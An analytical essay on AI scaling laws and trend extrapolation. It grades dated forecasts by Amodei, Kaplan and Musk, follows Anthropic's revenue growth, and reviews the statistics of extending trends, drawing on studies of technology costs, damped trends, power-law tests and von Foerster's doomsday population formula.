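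Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit this picture, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If that holds, models are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes.

The arithmetic doesn't fully answer the question from the audience. For horizons to grow tenfold in a year, uncorrected mistakes have to become ten times rarer, while Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by about 7% a year until the spring of 2026. The scaling law for loss doesn't explain why mistakes should fall so much faster than loss. RL may explain it, because it rewards finishing the task, so a model learns to check its work even if its predictions of ordinary text don't improve. In that case the trend in horizons depends on RL continuing to scale, and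 the loss curve is little evidence that it will.

### What the lines cost

Ord's best-known objection, made in his January 2025 essay "The Scaling Paradox", is that the scaling laws which set off the rush to build larger models show very poor returns. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about 8 times the compute. Ord accepts that AI has improved quickly, but he attributes this to enormous increases in companies' spending, and argues that a straight line on logarithmic axes hides how fast the cost rises.

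He later made the same point about RL. From graphs that OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute if the model used it to think for longer while answering, but would take about 10,000 times more if the compute went into RL training.

The arithmetic is right, and it applies to any log-linear trend, including Amodei's. One weakness of the argument is that cutting the loss by a tenth has no fixed value. It might slightly improve a model's style, or it might let the model write programs that run instead of failing, so spending that lowers the loss only a little can still earn a good return.

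The other reply is that compute keeps getting cheaper and more effective. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data and algorithms made a given amount of compute nearly twice as useful each year. At that rate, a developer with a constant compute budget would get the eightfold increase in effective compute needed to cut the loss by a tenth in a little over three years. Kaplan's estimate of three- to tenfold gains a year would shorten that to one or two years, but his estimate includes growth in compute as well as efficiency, so part of it reflects the rising spending that Ord objects to.

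Anthropic's loss fell by a tenth between April and November 2026. Either the company used far more compute to train each model, or its methods improved much faster than they did in Patel and Han's experiments. McCandlish's statement about training compute supports the second explanation, but he was describing released models, and Anthropic has not released the model with the lowest loss.

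## How have the leaders' dated forecasts turned out?

Early in 2026 Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Most of his forecasts look only one to three years ahead, so an error of that size can make a forecast miss its date. The table lists the main dated forecasts by Amodei, Kaplan and Musk, who all have physics degrees.

| Who | Forecast | Made | Due | By December 2026 |
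|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2020 | July 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | In an hour's talk, a model could seem like a "generally well educated human" | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Came true |
| Amodei | Models costing about $1 billion, then up to $10 billion | September 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | Probably about a year late |
| Musk | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
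| Amodei | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | October 2024 | No firm date | Not here yet |
| Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic, missed in general |
| Amodei | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in a year | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed in general |
| Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due |
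| Kaplan | AI able to do "most white-collar work" in two to three years | December 2025 | December 2027 to December 2028 | Not yet due |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human this year, or next year at the latest | January 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue "before 2030" | Early 2026 | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws last "only a year or two longer" | June 2026 | June 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |

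### Conversation, cost and code

Amodei's best forecast was about conversation. When he made it, he told Patel that a model could converse at the level he predicted without taking over most AI research or changing how the economy works. He said research depends heavily on the thousand or so best experts, and a model that was merely better than the average person might not speed them up much. He also expected "mysterious frictions" when companies tried to fit a chatbot into their work. In 2026 Patel conceded that Amodei had been right, but Patel was still dissatisfied because he had assumed that such a model could do much of the work in an office.

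The forecast about cost is harder to grade because companies rarely publish what a model cost. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have cost about $700 million. That is well short of $10 billion in 2025, though experiments and failed runs would add a lot. In early 2026 Amodei explained the industry's finances with an example in which last year's model cost $1 billion and the next one $10 billion. He called these numbers stylised, but if they are roughly right, costs rose about a year later than he had forecast.

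Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard of prominent predictions, counts it as missed. He told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Anthropic's share filing that October supports his claim about Anthropic, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). But his audience in March 2025 had heard a forecast about code in general, which was wrong. His defence shows that the ability existed more or less on time in the company best placed to use it.

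He also said that people had misunderstood the forecast, because 90% of lines is a weak criterion. Writing all the lines would be a much stronger one, doing 90% of everything an engineer does (including testing, setting up computers and writing memos) would be stronger again, and needing 90% fewer engineers would be stronger still. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the instructions that computers run, and Amodei agreed. The weakness of the criterion makes the forecast less impressive as well as less alarming, and Amodei could have said so in 2025.

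Another of his warnings from 2023 can't be judged right or wrong. He told the US Senate that models might help people carry out large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. He explained to Patel that Anthropic had spent about six months with specialists studying which steps of an attack a model could help with. Models usually failed at the hardest steps but occasionally succeeded, and they did better than earlier models. He extrapolated from that and put the risk at perhaps 50-50. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give such help. But in June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) still described biological risks as something that "may soon follow" the risks to computer security.

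### Is powerful AI getting closer?

Amodei uses "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", to mean systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners and can do any digital work a person can. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel there was an even chance it would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". In June he wrote that one or two more years of scaling would probably be enough to reach it.

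In March 2025, the middle of the forecast range for powerful AI was about 22 months away. In June 2026, 15 months later, it was about 18 months away, so the expected date had slipped by 11 months. If the remaining time kept shrinking at that rate, powerful AI would arrive in early 2032, though two loosely worded statements are a poor basis for a projection.

The sceptics' suspicion that technology leaders always predict a breakthrough in two or three years fits Musk much better than Amodei, whose two to three years in 2023 referred to a lower level of ability, which models did reach. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. In 2024 he brought the date forward to 2025, and in January 2026 he moved it back to the end of that year or the next. Extrapolating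 a steady trend in any measurement would not produce that sequence of dates. For most of the decade after 2015, he also kept promising fully self-driving Teslas within about a year.

Kaplan has given fewer dates. In the Guardian interview with the forecast about office work, he also said that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Both dates are still in the future.

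### The word "exponential"

Amodei wrote in his June essay that AI's scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows. Critics correctly objected that month that the laws predict no such increase. The 2020 study he links to measured loss, not general ability, and found a power law rather than an exponential relationship.

If ability grew exponentially with compute, each equal addition of compute would multiply ability by the same factor. If one extra unit doubled a model's ability, ten extra units would multiply it by about a thousand. Under a power law, ten extra units matter less and less as total compute rises.

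Amodei knows this, having told Patel a few months earlier that returns were log-linear. In 2023 he had also told Patel he was sceptical of any "precise mathematical or exponential prediction" and thought of AI as on "a metaphorical exponential".

He could defend a claim of exponential growth over time. METR's time horizon, for example, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Amodei says the industry's compute triples each year. If compute explained all of the growth in the time horizon, the horizon would rise as compute to the power of 2.1. That is steep, but it is still a power law, and better algorithms account for some of the growth.

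The mistake matters in an essay written to persuade legislators. A reader who believed the sentence would expect a little more computing power to bring a huge leap in ability. The forecast actually requires companies to keep multiplying their computing power, which costs more each time and which they could stop doing. The essay's case for acting soon doesn't depend on the sentence, though, because legislators have little time if the trends over time continue for another two years.

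### Tenfold a year

Of the trends Amodei describes, Anthropic's revenue growth is the steadiest. He told Patel that revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He called this growth "bizarre", said it obviously couldn't go on for ever, and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026.

In the table below, the annualised revenue figures (the current rate scaled to a full year) up to May 2026 come from *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of the company by the investment firm InterCapital. The August figure is four times the third-quarter revenue given in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The last column shows exact tenfold growth, passing through $9 billion at the end of 2025.

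| Date | Annualised revenue | Tenfold-a-year line |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $23 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | $68 billion | $38 billion |

The revenue curve did bend in 2026, first upwards and then downwards. Tenfold growth in a year requires 78% a quarter. By Nolan's figures, revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, equivalent to 35-fold and less than fivefold growth over a year. The company was so far ahead of the tenfold trend by August that it needs to grow by only another third to end the year on it, at $90 billion.

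Measured growth therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) compares that half-year with $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, a fourteenfold rise. InterCapital quotes Amodei as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. That makes sense only as an annual rate, since revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling for four quarters in a row gives 81-fold growth. At that rate, annualised revenue would have exceeded $700 billion by the end of the year.

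None of the explanations for the slowdown involves scaling laws. Mowshowitz blames customers' dislike of several Claude models, a strong rival from OpenAI, and problems with how long Anthropic keeps users' data. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so the cuts explain only a little of the slowdown.

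The trend must end fairly soon in any case. Growing tenfold each year, $90 billion at the end of 2026 would become $90 trillion at the end of 2029, not far below the world's current annual output.

### Why not buy more computers?

Spending can show how much a forecaster trusts a trend. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than some rivals if it expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel reasoned that this would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so the company should want the largest data centre it could get.

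Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it can use them. If he trusted the tenfold trend, he would plan for $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2027 and sign contracts for $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, and it could not insure against that. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if powerful AI arrived a year late. He was also less sure of sales than of the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to arrive after powerful AI exists, or conceivably five.

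This caution is consistent with Amodei honestly believing his dates. Someone who thinks revenue is equally likely to reach $1 trillion or $300 billion would have a 50% chance of going bankrupt if they planned for the higher figure. The caution shows that Amodei treats the date as a hunch, which is what he calls it, but not that he secretly expects slow progress.

Patel objected that real geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research if customers were slow to hire them. Amodei, one of the best-known believers in scaling, answered with the same arithmetic of diminishing returns that its critics use. He said that a company that raised the share of its compute spent on training from half to 70% would get a model only 1.4 times as large, and that the money might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. With the 2020 exponent, 1.4 times the compute lowers the loss by less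 than 2%.

Nolan reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. If those contracts ran for five years, they would cost about $180 billion a year, which is more than two and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but less than a fifth of what Amodei said the tenfold trend would require. Anthropic is betting on several more years of fast growth, but on far less than the tenfold trend would bring.

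So far the company seems to have been too cautious. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, although Patel said it had told investors to expect profits from 2028. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, mainly, according to the filing, because it bought compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts. A company that has to buy compute this way has probably underestimated demand.

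### How other forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

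The comparisons below come from Todd, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Cybench tests computer security skills.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
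| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

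The survey medians for 2025 show that "almost everyone" is slightly overstated, since people who forecast one year ahead were nearly exact on FrontierMath. The large errors were in longer-range forecasts and in mathematics, where more than a thousand researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by 28 years. Todd gave a famous problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. He says he hedged between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress after it, and should have just extended the faster trend.

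The experts may be about to repeat the mistake. In spring 2026, their median date for an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from a horizon of 3.1 hours to eight hours requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take five months at METR's latest rate and less than ten months at the slower rate it measured in 2025.

The gap is much wider for general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, assuming it arrives this century. By their definition, a system on sale has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. This strict definition makes their date somewhat later than one for Amodei's country of geniuses would be, but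 hardly by 20 years.

AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression of well-known forecasters than Todd does, because only one of the five predictions it has settled came true. The difference is partly due to scoring. If something predicted to take six months takes 12, the site records a miss, while Todd records a small error. The site also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

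One of its misses is a forecast by Sam Altman, who has no physics training. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a computer scientist who used to run Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy". In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind, also a computer scientist, was already giving 2028 as his average date for human-level AI, and he has hardly changed it since.

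The most detailed forecast was *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied philosophy. It described month by month how AI might take over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario expected, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario expected after 24 months takes 32. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. By these standards, Amodei's forecasts have been about as accurate as those of Kokotajlo, who follows the same trends, and much more accurate than those of Musk, who also has a physics degree.

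### Wrong about the models, or about the economy?

Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve were mostly right about its effects. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Amodei, by contrast, was roughly right about what models could do, but there is little evidence so far for his forecast about entry-level jobs, which could still come true by 2030.

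Slow adoption is the usual explanation. Amodei told Patel that a developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, immediately, but a large company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and then a plan for introducing it to 3,000 developers. Patel called this sort of explanation "cope". He argued that an AI system should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's entire files in minutes and copies of a good one are all equally good. Yet companies go to the trouble of hiring people, and the world pays workers upwards of $50 trillion a year.

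Companies have adopted AI quickly. Forecasters expected people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Revenue has also beaten nearly every forecast. But AI hasn't had a visible effect on output and jobs. Anthropic is a good place to look for the reason, because it doesn't have to persuade reluctant lawyers and can use its own models before anyone else.

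In early 2026, when Claude was already writing 90% of the company's code, Amodei estimated that coding models made its work as a whole 15% to 20% faster. Six months earlier, at the end of the period he had forecast, it was perhaps 5%. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it in no time, then

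speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

A speed-up of 15% to 20% means that AI was saving only 13% to 17% of the total effort, although it wrote nine in ten lines of code. The remaining effort went on deciding what to build, checking it, waiting for experiments and other engineering work. So, at least at Anthropic, the gap between AI's share of the code and the speed-up came from work that models couldn't yet do or that people still had to check, not from slow adoption. Amodei's error in the code forecast was to choose a measure that is a poor guide to output or jobs.

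By the same formula, the small effects so far are weak evidence about the next few years. When AI saves half the effort, work goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the speedup comes at the end, when models take over the last few tasks that still need a person. If those tasks turn out to be the hard ones, such as judging whether a piece of work was worth doing, employment could look normal for years after a model passes every test Amodei has named.

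## When is it reasonable to extend a trend line?

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on thousands of series unrelated to AI. They usually do this by hindcasting, which means hiding everything after some past date, forecasting from the earlier data and comparing the forecast with what happened.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They assumed that

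log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change and the shock is random. The effect of a shock lasts, because each year starts from where the previous one ended. They therefore extended the trend from the latest cost instead of from a line through all the points, and took its slope from the previous m years. On these assumptions, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

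τ + τ² / m

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the slope, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical forecast error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 years of history | Error with 20 years of history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
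| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five years of history. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if each year's shock were independent, because good years tended to follow good years. Forecasts based on longer histories had smaller errors. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there were signs that costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

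This is a good record for such a simple method, but the range of likely outcomes widens quickly. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years and stood at 82 cents a watt in 2013. From those figures, the method forecasts 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range of 6 cents to $1.28. The actual price was around 10 cents.

The record also depends on which technologies the study included. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement from each technology's whole history, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results therefore apply best when the forecaster already knows that a technology will keep improving.

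They also found that technologies that improved quickly were more erratic. DNA sequencing improved fastest. The natural logarithm of its cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with a typical shock almost as large. METR's time horizon, growing tenfold a year, rises by 2.3 on the same scale. No technology in the study improved nearly that fast, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to how far anyone can extend METR's line.

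Experience of making something could plausibly make it cheaper, so forecasters sometimes plot cost against total past production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows steadily, total past production rises along with the date, and historical data can't show which of the two matters.

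### Damped trends

Business forecasters often expect a trend to fade. They add less growth for each further step into the future:

forecast m steps ahead = current level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)

If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9, growth shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the total increase cannot exceed nine times the current trend.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested this on 1,001 series from business, economics and demography, estimating φ from the data for each one. Damped trends had an average error of 16.2%, against 18.1% for straight trends. The two methods were almost equally accurate one step ahead, but at twelve steps the errors were 16.7% for damped trends and 19.9% for straight ones. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Gardner, one of the method's inventors, calls it the most accurate way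 to extrapolate on average. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, also describes it as hard to outperform and notes that constant trends forecast too high at long range.

Most of the 1,001 series were monthly or quarterly, with erratic trends. In a smaller sample that Gardner and McKenzie examined separately, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and damping made little difference to forecast accuracy. Trends in AI are more like those yearly series.

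Damping would have made one recent AI forecast worse. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months, which implies a horizon of 146 minutes nine months after that model's release. Reducing the growth rate by 10% each month (φ = 0.9) lowers the forecast to 104 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes.

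It still isn't safe to assume that the faster pace will last. Gardner quotes a warning from Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and found that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. Someone who extends the fall in pretraining loss at its 2026 pace is also forecasting from an accelerating trend.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

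A straight line on logarithmic axes is unreliable evidence of a power law, although people often assume it shows one because power laws are straight on those axes. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three looked roughly straight.

Clauset and colleagues proposed a stricter test. A researcher fits a power law, measures the largest gap between the fit and the data, and then generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted law. If fewer than one in ten has a gap that large, the researcher rejects the power law. They applied the test to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed, including those on earthquakes, wildfires and the wealth of the richest Americans.

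Even when a data set passed the test, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, nearly always remained a possible alternative. The power law was truly convincing for only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

This matters most to someone who wants to extrapolate. Suppose that the true relation, with logarithms to base 10, is

log y = −log x − 0.05 × (log x)²

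This curve bends slightly on logarithmic axes. A straight line that meets it at x = 10 and x = 100 stays within 3% of it between those points, a difference few experiments could detect. At x = 1,000,000, the line is ten times too high.

Clauset and colleagues devised their tests for data on how often values of each size occur. A scaling law relates an input to an output, so researchers can't apply those tests directly to a loss curve, but they can compare how well a power law and other formulas fit it. When Barkeshli and colleagues did this, power laws fitted nearly all their loss curves much better than exponentials did.

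Those results rule out an exponential, but a gently bending curve like the one above would be much harder to rule out. A better test is to predict the result of a run far larger than any in the fit, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's website. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind announced in October 2017.

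GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 570,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 3.4 × 10²³ operations, so the trend line reaches 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations by March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵, so the extrapolation is more than 9,000 times too high. Even if 10²⁶ operations cost only $140 million, as in the earlier example, a training run on the trend line would have cost about $270 billion.

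Part of the error comes from using AlphaGo Zero as the endpoint, because it was an unusually large run for its time. GPT-3, published 31 months later, used slightly less compute. Epoch AI later estimated from a larger set of models that leading models' compute grew by a factor of four to five each year. Even with 4.5-fold yearly growth, a forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero is about 60 times too high for GPT-4. A forecast that starts from the latest point, as in Farmer and Lafond's method, performs badly when that point is an outlier.

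The larger problem was money. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. Amodei and Hernandez believed that by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware costing millions of dollars. A field can move very quickly from cheap experiments to expensive ones, but it can't keep increasing its spending at that rate.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years if companies had enough reason to pay, though they warned that cost would eventually slow it, and they did not forecast GPT-4's compute. The trend was already slowing when they published.

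### A population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

On the date in the title, the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The population roughly doubles each time the time remaining halves, so each doubling is faster than the last, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A graph of population against the time remaining is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

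| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, the forecast looked too low. But the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, and then started to fall. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.8%. Anyone who checked only the total population would have missed the change for decades.

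Population growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now. More children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became easier to get. Von Foerster and his colleagues had suggested that growth sped up because larger populations cooperate better against natural hazards. That might explain falling death rates, but it does little to explain how many children people want.

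A simple check could have exposed the problem in 1960. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left before its famous date, which comes to 4% for the whole world by 2002. Few countries have ever sustained that rate from births alone. The curve therefore had to fail at least 24 years before that date, even if nobody could have known when people would start to have fewer children.

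### How long should a trend last?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue about as far into the future as it reaches into the past. By that rule, a five-year trend would continue for about five more years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made an argument in 1993 that gives some support to this. If someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life, it is equally likely to be in the first half or the second. The chance that it will last at least k more times its present age is

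1 / (1 + k)

By this argument, a five-year trend has a 50% chance of lasting another five years and a 20% chance of lasting another 20. But people seldom notice trends at random moments. They tend to draw the graph after an unusually good run, when the trend may be about to slow.

The error formula gives another reason for care at that distance. Its two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the history (τ = m), and beyond that point a misjudged slope contributes more error than future shocks. Gardner discusses stricter advice from the business forecaster J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues, which is to damp a trend towards zero, or average it with similar series, whenever the forecast is longer than the history. Gardner thinks this is too cautious, because a merger or a change of policy can make most of a company's history irrelevant even when there is good reason to expect growth.

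Kokotajlo's rule would have allowed both failed extrapolations. The compute trend covered a little over five years, and GPT-4 arrived a little over five years later. The population estimates covered nearly two thousand years, yet the growth rate began to fall within a decade of the forecast. The rule works better as an upper limit for someone who knows nothing else about a trend than as a reason for confidence.

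Kaplan argues that a relation that has held over many orders of magnitude will probably hold much further, judging a trend by its range rather than its age. This argument is stronger when researchers can vary the input themselves. If they have tested a relation over a 100,000-fold range of compute, another tenfold increase extends that range by only a fifth on a logarithmic scale, although the new run costs more than all the earlier ones together.

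But those orders of magnitude are all on the horizontal axis. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, a 100,000-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 44%. Many formulas can fit a quantity that changes so little. The force of gravity, by contrast, changes ten-billion-fold over a 100,000-fold range of distance, so a small error in Newton's formula would be far easier to detect.

Physicists also have more varied evidence for their laws than AI researchers have for scaling laws. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, point out that physical laws have centuries of precise measurement behind them. The exponents of scaling laws can change with how researchers prepare the data or how a network learns, and even the power-law form may come from fits that are too restrictive. Lavie, Levi and Kahn still regard the general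 pattern as an important guide to choices about data and compute.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their June 2024 essay "AI scaling myths" that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, whereas users care about what it can do, and that no law guarantees that larger models will gain new abilities. They also expected good training text to become scarce and expensive, doubted that synthetic data could replace it, and noted that companies were under pressure to make models smaller. They thought scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over.

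Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about ability has held up, since forecasting what a model will do still requires evidence beyond its loss. They were also right about the pressure to make models smaller, which affected several companies' choices in 2025. But the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell considerably in 2026, so pretraining was still producing gains, whatever share of them came from compute. Models also became far more capable during the period when Narayanan and Kapoor thought progress from scaling might end.

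Some critics of scaling gave almost no chance that it alone would lead to general intelligence. That claim is hard to test, because no leading company has scaled up without also changing its data and methods. If general intelligence arrives, critics will be able to credit the new methods, and supporters of scaling will point out that those methods needed enormous amounts of compute.

### Can a scaling law be refuted?

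In 2025 an interviewer asked Kaplan what sign would convince him that the curve was changing. He called it a hard question and named no sign. He said he mostly used scaling laws to check whether a training run was broken. Whenever scaling had seemed to fail in the previous five years, he said, "it was because we were doing it wrong". The cause might be a poor network design, a hidden bottleneck or arithmetic with too little precision.

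Astronomers have reasoned this way with both good and bad results. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's law of gravity predicted it would be. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's law predicted, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, which showed that Newton's law was slightly inaccurate.

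Le Verrier reasonably suspected a hidden planet both times. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart because they could look for each planet without assuming that Newton was right. Engineers can check for a fault in training similarly. Suppose a scaling law predicts a loss of 2.30 for a new model and the run ends at 2.40. If the engineers find an error in the arithmetic, show on small models that it raises the loss, correct it and get 2.31 on a second run, they have good reason to keep the law. If they find nothing and still blame the training, their only evidence for a fault is that the result disagrees with the law.

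A scaling law describes what a model can achieve when its developers train it well, so a single bad run can't refute it. But if researchers count a run as well trained only when it lands on the curve, no disappointing result can count against the law. Refitting the law after each disappointment can protect it in a similar way, because a researcher who is free to raise the estimate of the irreducible loss can make the formula flatten wherever the results do.

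An unexpectedly low loss is much harder to attribute to a mistake than a high one, because mistakes in training nearly always make a model worse. The main exception is test text leaking into the training data, which engineers can check for. If a clean run beats the curve by more than the usual variation, the formula is wrong, or at least doesn't describe the best the new method can do.

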